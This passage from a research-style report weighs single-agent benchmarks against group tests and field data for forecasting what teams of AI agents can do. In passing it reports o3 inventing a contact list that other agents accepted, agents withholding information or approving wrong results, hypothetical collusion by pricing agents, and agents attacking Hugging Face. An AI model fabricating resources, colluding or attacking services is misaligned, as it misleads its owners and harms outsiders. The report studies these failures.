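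The agents did not communicate well by default, however. Managers assumed that their helpers knew things they had never been told, and helpers did not pass messages on to each other. Yan blames the models' training, which had never required such communication, and says each problem took dedicated work to fix. He expects the next generation of models to start closing the remaining gaps. That is still an argument for better models, but a developer who trains agents to coordinate needs some group test to find out whether the training worked. Epoch AI also expects training to replace hand-written roles for agents, and that training would need a group test too.

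The AI Village offers some evidence that errors fade in later models. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. The other agents agreed that it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours. GPT-5.2 has not invented resources like this. Tekofsky also reports that single agents given some of the Village's goals typically did about as well as the whole group. But the Village has only one instance of each model, with its own accumulated memories, so a later model's better conduct might have other causes.

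The false contact list also shows where this argument is weakest. One agent made the error, but the damage depended on how readily the others agreed with it. A model that invents things less often would start fewer such episodes, but each false belief might still spread just as far. The argument also covers only mistakes, not conflict or collusion between agents that are competently pursuing their goals.

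### The advantage of a long record

Single-agent measurements provide a long, consistent record of progress, a practical advantage that group tests can't yet match. METR's series runs from GPT-2, which could manage tasks that took programmers about two seconds, to models that can manage tasks that take them many hours. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated 14 models and found that the new values generally fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). METR's series and the ECI also support each other. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October.

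No comparable record exists for groups. A test of shared fisheries and a test of competing vending machines have no common scale. The method behind the ECI could in principle create a common scale, but it would need results from many groups that had each taken several of the same tests.

The single-agent record is imperfect too, because some of the progress forecasters extrapolate from it may come from groups of agents. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, and one of its options is Claude Code, which can start helper agents. The ECI includes o3-pro, which uses several instances. More importantly, a long record helps only if it measures something relevant to the forecast.

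### What happens with thousands of copies

A time horizon doesn't measure how agents affect a market or a shared resource. Suppose a thousand firms each use an agent to rent warehouse space, and every agent excels at finding the best site. A planner can't predict from their horizons how high they will push the rent when they all want the same site. For a shared aquifer, a forecaster can't even assume that better agents lead to a better outcome, since better irrigation agents might drain it sooner.

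Forecasting what a workforce of agents can do from one agent's time horizon has a related problem, because it assumes that the copies' abilities can be added together. Under METR's definition of a task, a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, since many people or agents could solve them in parallel. A thousand agents with one-hour horizons can therefore do a thousand separate one-hour tasks, but they may not be able to repair a complex system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

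Copies of an agent also don't make independent attempts at the same problem. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon (then about 2 hours 17 minutes), always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were independent and had a 50% chance of success, at least one of ten copies would succeed 99.9% of the time. With METR's pattern, and even odds on the mixed tasks, that figure is only about 67%, and someone would still have to recognise which copy was right.

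Defenders of single-agent tests can fairly answer that METR found this pattern by testing one agent repeatedly. A careful forecaster could allow for it, and also for falling returns as an owner adds agents, if somebody measured those returns. That answer works for copies that never affect each other, but not for the warehouse agents, because what each one should bid depends on the others.

### Evidence that would refute the view

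A fair trial would use groups built from several successive generations of models. Before each run, some forecasters would use only single-agent scores to predict the outcome, such as a finished program, the rent on a warehouse or the water left in an aquifer. Others would also see results from a few earlier group tests. If the second set of forecasts was clearly and repeatedly better, single-agent tests would not be enough for that kind of question. They might still be enough for other kinds, since the result could easily differ between software teams and markets.

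More direct evidence against the view would be that groups whose members have the same scores reliably reach very different outcomes under different rules of interaction, or that coordination failures stay at least as common while members' ECI scores rise by 20 or 30 points. If teams of weaker models regularly beat a stronger model at the same cost, forecasters would also have to give up the idea that the best model sets the pace of progress. A single dramatic group failure would be much weaker evidence, because defenders of the view accept that such failures happen and dispute only whether they will last.

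## The case for planning from institutions and actual use

Some researchers start from the firms, courts and regulators that decide what agents may do, while forecasters who trust single-agent scores and those who want group tests both start from the agents. To learn how agents will change insurance, these researchers would look first at insurers' contracts, liability law, and how many claims agents already handle. They would give much less weight to laboratory scores, whether from one agent or a group.

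The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton University that studies how to evaluate AI agents, wrote it with Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change.

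### From a method to a social effect

*AI as Normal Technology* separates four steps that forecasts often treat as one. The examples below come from Narayanan's slide version of the essay.

| Step | What happens | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop more capable methods | Language models | Benchmark scores |
| Innovation | Companies build products on them | An AI code editor | Professionals' results with and without the product |
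| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys of who uses them, and for how many hours |
| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, norms and laws adapt | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators |

Progress at one step doesn't guarantee progress at the next. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

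Adoption can also look larger than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The essay puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used it. Doubling those hours would therefore have added as much as doubling the gain per hour, but a capability test measures only the gain per hour. The usage figures are now old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones.

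Diffusion took longest in the essay's main historical case, electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Law can also slow or speed up a technology. The self-driving company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Registrations of small drones rose quickly after American regulators set clear rules in 2016.

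Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benchmarks measure invention and provide little information about the later steps. They add that the tasks easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work. Much the same seems true of most group tests. A team of agents that wins a simulated negotiation, for example, has succeeded in a setting with no legal department, existing supplier or manager who has to approve the contract.

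Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their view more conditional. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity intervenes, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study AI progress, the pace of diffusion and the bottlenecks between the two. They call advanced AI transformative, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

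The exception for self-improving AI is a major concession, because most people who expect fast change expect self-improving AI to cause it. A laboratory whose agents do its research can also adopt a new model without waiting for customers, courts or other firms.

### How much extra code reaches users

The best evidence for bottlenecks comes from software, where people adopted AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They used public activity and Microsoft's internal data to work out when each developer first used an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, so that hidden AI use in the comparison group would not distort the result.

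The study covers autocomplete, interactive agents that edit code while a programmer supervises, and autonomous agents that work on a task on their own and then submit a proposal. In the table, a commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Increase 21–30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
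|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

Demirer and colleagues add these effects together and find, as their main result, that AI raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. The 30% leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. The gap is still wide when those agents are also left out of the commit figure, with commits up about 145% and releases up 30%.

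The release figure is also the least reliable. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and it varies by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to almost zero for OpenAI's Codex. Some of the rise in commits may reflect busy developers trying new tools, since developers who adopted Docker, which isn't an AI tool, made 23% more commits in the long run.

To explain the pattern, the researchers model software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. If the output from below grows by a factor A and human effort stays fixed, the next stage grows by a factor of

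[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ is how easily that output can substitute for human effort. The autocomplete results fit θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. As A grows without limit, A^(−3) goes to zero and the next stage grows by a factor of at most 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. After the gain passes through all five later stages, an unlimited supply of code raises releases by only about 9%.

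Demirer and colleagues call this model highly stylised, and the limit depends on people continuing to do the later work. Autonomous agents already increase pull requests more than commits, because they open pull requests themselves, and the researchers think the gap between writing and shipping code may narrow as AI takes over more stages. That depends partly on whether one agent can reliably review another's code, which testing the two together could help to show.

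Users are also a bottleneck. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The apps may be poor, or people may have no more attention to give, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that firms build for their own use.

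Research using a different method found similar results for older tools. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to the paper's dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), this level of AI use raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

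### What firms report

Outside software, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. Fortune (2025) reported in December that 30% of organisations in a Deloitte survey were exploring agents and 11% were using them in production. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 37% reported that AI contributed to their operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*.

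The 37% figure covers AI of every kind, and a firm can profit from AI without using agents, so the figure isn't proof that agents are mostly unprofitable. It is also a share of respondents, so it doesn't measure how large the profits were.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses, including many small firms, whether they use AI. This makes its survey a better guide to the spread of AI than a consultancy's poll. Still, a "yes" could mean that one employee uses a chatbot or that a hundred AI agents make purchases.

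### What field records miss when agents meet

Suppose food companies use agents to buy cardboard, and cardboard makers use agents to sell it. A planner wants to know whether the agents' dealings raise prices. Four kinds of field records could help.

Usage records are the most detailed evidence. Researchers can study coding agents on GitHub because many leave a label on their work, such as the branch name that marks a pull request from Codex. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) uses this public activity to follow what agents contribute and how the code changes afterwards. Deals between agents buying and selling cardboard leave no such public record. If the buyer's agent runs on one company's model and the seller's on another's, each company sees only its own agent's side. Only a marketplace that hosted both agents would have the whole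 exchange and every rival offer.

Surveys of firms would show how many use purchasing agents and whether managers think the agents save money. But managers may not know when the other party to a deal was also an agent. The results could also mislead. If cardboard makers' sales agents had learned to keep prices high together, each company would truthfully report that its agent had raised profits.

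Liability claims put a monetary value on harm, which surveys rarely do. But a claim requires a victim who has noticed the loss, knows whom to sue and can show what caused it, so a buyer who overpays by 2% will probably never sue. *AI as Normal Technology* identifies uncertainty about causation as one of liability's main limits, and causation is harder to establish when two agents respond to each other.

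Incident registers collect failures from many firms, so they can reveal a pattern that no single firm would notice. According to the essay, the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists find interesting. Registers also leave out the deals that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A full investigation of one incident can sometimes establish which agent influenced which, but a short register entry usually can't.

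The essay recommends mandatory reporting, which would improve the registers. For the cardboard market, though, the most useful record would be a marketplace log that marks which offers came from agents, which someone would first have to require or build.

### When the records come too late

An obvious objection to planning from field records is that they arrive after the effect. The first widely used coding agent appeared in February 2025, and Demirer and colleagues published their study in May 2026. By then the effect had already risen sharply among Claude Code's earliest adopters, after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. A 15-month delay is tolerable for a slow change in how programmers work, but less so for a market that can fail in an afternoon, as American share trading did in the Flash Crash of 2010.

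Narayanan and Kapoor cite that crash as a case where regulators responded well, because it led to new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. More broadly, they argue for resilience, meaning preparations that limit damage whatever its cause. This works if the first failure is survivable. But whoever sets a circuit breaker has to guess how far and how fast agents can move a price, and running agents against each other in a simulated market is one way to improve that guess.

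The comparison with electricity may also fail where agents don't need a human counterpart. Electricity transformed factories only after people changed how they worked. Once a buyer's agent deals directly with a seller's agent, an upgrade to either model can change the market without anyone forming new habits. German petrol stations, for example, adopted pricing algorithms without drivers having to do anything new.

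An owner still has to trust an agent with money, and the Deloitte figures suggest that few did in 2025. According to the essay, firms will hold back from poorly controlled AI because its errors would cost too much. That argument is good for harm to the owner but weaker for harm to outsiders. Cardboard makers whose agents collude, for example, would have no commercial reason to stop them, and the essay itself blames past races to cut safety on companies that could pass the costs to others.

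Some rules have to exist before there are any data. Courts need to know whether an agent's promise binds its owner, and marketplaces need to know which records to keep. Field data can't help lawmakers choose between two rules for a market that doesn't exist yet. The essay accepts that early legal clarity can help, and credits a US law from 2000 with building trust in online trade by making electronic signatures valid. A review in Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, likewise reads Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as leaving room for laws against harms from today's AI and its near successors.

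### Using both kinds of evidence

The leading defenders of the institutional view also test agents, so the disagreement is smaller than it first seems. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote a paper on measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Their *At a glance* lists an April 2026 project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks. They mainly object to tests that leave out the conditions of real work, and a group test can include some of those conditions, such as an approval step, a spending limit or a reviewer who rejects bad work.

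Researchers can test institutions with agents in them, for instance by running the same buyers and sellers under two sets of auction rules. A planner can't learn from such a test how many cardboard buyers will use agents next year, and needs surveys and usage records for that. Until those records exist, the planner should be suspicious of any forecast that multiplies a laboratory result by the number of firms in the market.

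## Does a group of agents achieve more than the same effort spent on agents working alone?

If ten agents working together can finish a job that one agent can't finish with the same amount of computation, forecasts based on single-agent scores are too low. If they can't, a group is mainly a way to use more computation at once, and forecasters can treat adding agents as adding computation. Many comparisons don't settle the question because the group that won also used more computation. For example, Anthropic's research system used 3.75 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the single agent it beat.

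### How a matched-budget comparison works

A matched-budget comparison gives a group and lone agents the same total computation, measured in tokens or cost. As in a test of one agent, the evaluator fixes the task, model, tools and instructions, then sets a total budget of, say, ten million tokens. In the first condition, a group of ten agents shares the budget, and every message they write or read counts against it. In the second, a lone agent gets all ten million tokens. In the third, ten agents get a million each and never communicate, and the evaluator pools their results. The evaluator runs each condition many times and compares the scores.

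Comparing the group with a single agent given the same total effort shows whether dividing the work helped. Comparing it with ten agents that can't communicate shows whether communication helped. A group can easily do better than one of these baselines but not the other.

Token counts and dollar costs don't measure how long a task takes. Epoch AI reports that working in parallel cut research time in Anthropic's system by up to 90% on complex queries. A firm in a hurry might pay for that speed even if the group does worse at equal cost.

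Token use per agent is a poor substitute for total token use. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had groups of different sizes build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in groups of about eight, but the total still rose as the group grew, and the owner pays for the total. Low token use per agent also doesn't show that eight agents built anything better than one agent could have built with the same total number of tokens.

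Giving a group and a single agent equal budgets doesn't make the comparison fair if the group also gets more information. Ao and colleagues proved that when two arrangements differ in tools, retrieved text or transcript length, nobody can tell whether coordination caused a difference in their results. Citing this result, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov kept the model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompts the same in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and gave five arrangements the same 100 questions from a prediction market. They let total computation vary and reported it as a result. No two arrangements differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons, but 100 questions are too few to detect modest differences, so the arrangements may still differ in quality.

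### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

In August 2026 Anthropic tested whether cooperation helps agents find security flaws in software. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned other agents to particular parts of the code and had them work separately. Both methods used Claude Mythos Preview.

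| | Cooperating agents | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core directories only | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The cooperating agents seem three times as productive, but they could search anywhere, while the separate agents had to stay in each project's core directories. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside those directories. The last row of the table excludes them, and Anthropic calls the resulting rates comparable.

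By this rough estimate, the group is still about 50% ahead. The correction also puts the group at a disadvantage, because it removes half of the findings but none of the tokens used to find them. But 21 flaws from one run is a small count, and another run could easily change the rate. The group had the advantage of choosing where to look, but Anthropic could have given lone agents the same freedom. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that talking to each other helped the agents.

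The group also found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, although Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary. The separate agents used 6.5 million tokens and added only nine flaws to the group's total, bringing it to 275. The group was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate when it stopped, and at that rate it would have found about 60 more with another 6.5 million tokens.

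A group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws, so the choice of model probably mattered more than how the agents were organised. The cooperating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search, which is plausible but goes beyond this result.

### Choosing a strong enough lone agent

A group can also look good because it is compared with a weak baseline. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) reviews tests on single maths problems, short pieces of code and brief factual questions. A fair baseline for these is one model that answers several times and submits its most common answer. Automatically designed groups beat this baseline by a few points at most, and majority voting alone accounts for most of the gains that researchers had credited to debate between agents. According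 to the review, such questions also don't require coordination, so they can't show whether a group's structure helps.

A stronger baseline is one agent that plays every role in the group. Suppose a planner, a coder and a reviewer all run on the same model. A single agent can instead get the planner's instructions and write a plan, then get the coder's instructions in the same conversation, and so on. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that this produces the same distribution of results as three separate agents if the single agent sees the same text at each step as the separate agent would, the tools behave predictably, and the choice of who goes next depends only on the visible history. The results match because both procedures then put the same text into the same model at each step.

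In practice, the lone agent sees the whole conversation, which can help or distract it. The paper tested this with GPT-4o mini on workflows that a search program called AFlow had designed:

| Benchmark | Score, separate agents | Score, one agent in all roles | Cost, separate agents | Cost, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.39 | $0.28 |
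| GSM8K (maths) | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.13 | $0.70 |
| MATH (maths) | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.34 | $2.04 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.44 | $0.53 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.77 | $0.35 |

The lone agent did slightly worse than the separate agents on four of the six benchmarks, at the same cost or less. With workflows from OneFlow, the paper's own design program, it did at least as well on all six. It scored 81.4 on MBPP when it followed a OneFlow workflow, compared with 72.6 when it answered directly. Breaking the task into steps therefore helped, but giving those steps to separate agents did not improve the results.

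The savings from using a lone agent are less certain than the scores. A model can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed, and the paper's cost estimates assume that the lone agent reuses them perfectly. The researchers could measure speed directly with an open model, Qwen-3 8B. The lone agent took about as long as the separate agents (53.5 seconds against 55.0) and had over 40% more input tokens. Which is cheaper depends on how the evaluator counts text the model has already processed.

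This argument covers only teams whose members share a model and have no reason to keep secrets from each other. The flat-hunters' agents can't be merged into one because each serves a different owner. The argument also doesn't cover groups that mix models. In a pilot, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku together mostly did no better than the best workflow that used only one of them, though well-designed mixtures should be useful, according to the paper.

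The AI Village provides a rougher comparison on longer work. In its solo reruns, one agent typically did about as well as the whole group. The Village ran 4 to 11 agents at a time in 2025, so if one agent working the same hours really matches them, the group achieves between a quarter and an eleventh as much per unit of computation. But Tekofsky describes only a few reruns and gives no scores for them. Communication clearly helped in one case, a contest to play the most games. Agents told each other which games they were beating, and those that copied the choice scored higher than they would have alone. When the staff repeated the contest without shared information, each agent stuck with the first game it tried.

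### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups across six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. They tried four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised group, a lead agent assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised group, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid group has a lead agent but also lets the other agents message each other.

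| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best group, relative change | Worst group, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
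| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

The average change across all of these was −0.3%, but this obscures the differences between tasks. The financial tasks divide naturally. One agent reads the news, another reads regulatory filings, a third looks at operations, and the lead agent combines their findings. PlanCraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone and crafts the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, even though every agent could already see the inventory.

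Groups also had fewer reasoning tokens for each turn. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average and hybrid groups took 44.3. With a total of 4,800 reasoning tokens per agent or group, a single agent had about 670 per turn and a hybrid group had about 110.

Even this study may not have fully matched budgets. Single agents and hybrid groups succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 45.2%), but Kim and colleagues report five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agents. If both results are right, the groups used far more tokens in total, presumably on messages that the matching left out. That would have given the groups an advantage, and a stricter test would make them look worse.

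Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but its statistical support is weaker than the paper claims. The direct test is whether extra agents help less where the single agent's score is higher. That effect is significant in the basic analysis, but not after corrections for testing many effects and having only six benchmarks. The finding that systems do better on tasks where single agents do better remains significant after both corrections, but it is unsurprising.

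Kim and colleagues also tried to predict how often each system would succeed. Using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, they explained 36.0% of the variation in systems held out from the analysis. Adding everything they had measured about coordination raised this to just 37.3%. But using the full analysis, they picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% using model ability alone. Measuring groups therefore helped little in predicting how well a system would do, but much more in choosing how to organise it. This is encouraging for people who forecast from single-agent tests, at least for small teams on tasks like these.

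The groups had at most nine agents, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, with margins of error of around 20 percentage points.

### When agents depend on each other's work

An agent that misses a software flaw doesn't spoil other agents' searches. To test work in which mistakes do spread, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tried five models and three sets of instructions: form your own teams, fill prescribed roles, or take assignments from a CEO agent. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were incomprehensible.

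How the agents worked together varied much more. Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests (proposed changes) that ended up in the game. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of a file that other agents wrote. An agent's score is the average across its files, weighted by how much of each file it wrote. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

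Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files and made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Their merge rates fell steeply as the groups grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

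A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents cooperate well or that they avoid each other. The experiment also didn't test a lone agent, so it doesn't show whether 80 Sonnet 5 agents built more than one could have built with the same number of tokens.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular frameworks for building groups of agents and found that gains over single agents were often minimal. After closely reading 150 records of runs, they sorted the failures into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They also provide a larger set of over 1,600 records. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the same scheme to another system, lists the individual failures, such as an agent withholding information, ignoring what another agent told it, or approving an incorrect result.

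According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's summary, the multi-agent systems failed between 41% and 87% of the time, and 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination. The list of failures includes repeating a finished step, stopping too early and acting against one's own stated reasoning, which lone agents also do, so a lone agent would not necessarily have avoided that 79%. Only running the same task with a single agent could show which failures the group caused.

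*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models "will be insufficient" to remove all the failures. Anthropic's trials fit this only partly. Newer models resolved the merge conflicts under every set of instructions, so this failure faded without a redesign of the group. But the games stayed bad, perhaps because, as Anthropic suspects, the models have poor taste in games rather than because they coordinate badly.

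### Facts that only one agent knows

A group might be most useful when no single agent has all the facts. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents shared favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

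Across 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups of the other models. If four voters each tossed a coin, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time. Most of the models therefore gained little or nothing from having the decisive facts somewhere in the group. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

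An owner who can put every fact into one prompt should do that instead of having several agents discuss them. The group results matter when the facts can't be combined this way, either because they belong to different owners or because there are too many for one model to read. For example, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent may not be allowed to pool patient records.

Sharing facts helps only if agents can tell which ones to believe. Anthropic tested this with one real agent and four scripted sources. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. The sources' reports overlapped, and one source lied at a fixed rate, so an attentive agent could eventually catch it contradicting the others. Nobody warned the agent that a source might lie. When that source lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the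 time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Anthropic points out that just making agents more trusting would help in the votes and hurt in the test with the liar. Mythos 5 did best in both, so it must have done something better than trusting everyone more or everyone less. The test with the liar also shows that evaluators can measure some of the skills a group needs by testing one agent with scripted partners, which takes much less compute than running whole groups.

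Agents in an open population may not exchange facts at all. On MoltBook, a social network with over two million agents, Li and colleagues posted tasks at three levels of difficulty: very hard exam questions, puzzles whose clues were spread over several contributions, and counting games in which each agent only had to add the next number. The population did worse on the exam questions than leading models working alone. Most posts at the two easier levels got no reply. When agents responded to the scattered clues, they often combined them correctly.

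Li and colleagues conclude that the agents don't interact enough for the group to be intelligent. Nobody had told the agents to solve the problems or rewarded them for it, so the test measures how inclined they are to help strangers more than what they could do if they tried. The test is still useful for planning because it shows that the number of agents in a population predicts very little about what they will achieve together.

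### Why separable work gains and interdependent work often loses

These results suggest that groups do best when the work divides into parts that agents can finish separately, as with financial research and searching for flaws. They often do worse than a lone agent when each step depends on the last, or when the group must merge its work into one product. Suppose a job has ten parts and an agent handles each part correctly 90% of the time. The group delivers nine correct parts on average if the parts are separate, but if one faulty part ruins the whole, it succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A lone agent can also make mistakes in a long chain of steps, but a group can add misunderstandings between agents.

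The same arithmetic shows why results for interdependent work can quickly go out of date. If a better model handles each part correctly 99% of the time, the separable job improves only from 9 correct parts to 9.9, while the interdependent job's chance of success rises from 35% to 90%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, so real gains would differ from these figures. But a large jump of this kind is consistent with the rise from at most 36% to 85% in the hidden-information votes, and with the sudden improvement in merge rates between model generations.

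Better models can also make groups less useful, because one agent can then handle more of today's tasks alone. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that on most tasks a group and a single agent either both succeeded or both failed. One agent can do an easy task without help, and if a task has one very hard part, a group gets stuck there just as a single agent does. The groups also used between 2.5 and 15 times as many tokens on two coding benchmarks. Groups may still do better on harder tasks that benchmarks don't yet include, so a forecaster shouldn't extend either trend without new tests.

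Whether groups achieve more across the economy as a whole depends heavily on how much work is separable. Epoch AI believes most economically relevant tasks are separable, but says the share is an open question. Real incidents don't show whether agents achieve more as a group either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 achieved a great deal together, but nobody has tried the same thing with lone agents on the same budget.

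### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary how much the parts of a task depend on each other and hold everything else constant. For example, an evaluator could specify three versions of a ten-part program, whose parts share nothing, a few data formats, or almost everything. The evaluator would have agents build each version under four arrangements with the same total budget, tools and information: one agent working freely, one agent playing every role, ten agents that never communicate, and ten agents that do. The evaluator would count every message, report the cost with and without savings from stored text, and have graders score the programs without knowing who built them. Repeating the experiment with three successive generations of models would show how the results are changing.

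If the communicating group beat every other arrangement on the connected versions, and its lead grew with each generation, forecasts from single-agent scores would increasingly underestimate what groups can do. If one agent playing every role matched the group, forecasters could treat a team as a single agent with a larger budget. If the silent agents matched the group on the unconnected version, as seems likely, the gains there would come from parallel work rather than cooperation.

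The main obstacle is the number of runs. To detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 385 runs of each combination. Three versions, four arrangements and three generations make 36 combinations, or nearly 14,000 runs. At $10 a run, that costs about $140,000, which a laboratory or a government institute could easily afford. At $18,000 a run, the amount Anthropic's nine-agent research project used, it would cost about $250 million, so forecasters will have to extrapolate from much shorter tasks for work on that scale.

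## Can a group's conduct be predicted from the conduct of its members?

A group of agents may behave differently from a lone agent even if it gets no more work done. Whether solo tests can predict the difference depends largely on what the evaluator records. An agent's average rate of lying or sharing may predict little about how a group will behave, but a full record of how the agent responds to others can predict a lot.

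### How an experiment on conduct works

The evaluator chooses a game or shared task and sets the payoffs, which are what each agent gains from each combination of choices. The evaluator then varies the model, the number of agents or their means of communication, one at a time, and runs each version many times. Each agent is also tested alone to predict what the group would do if interacting did not change its members' behavior, and the evaluator compares that prediction with what the group did. Many experiments omit this comparison, which makes their results harder to interpret.

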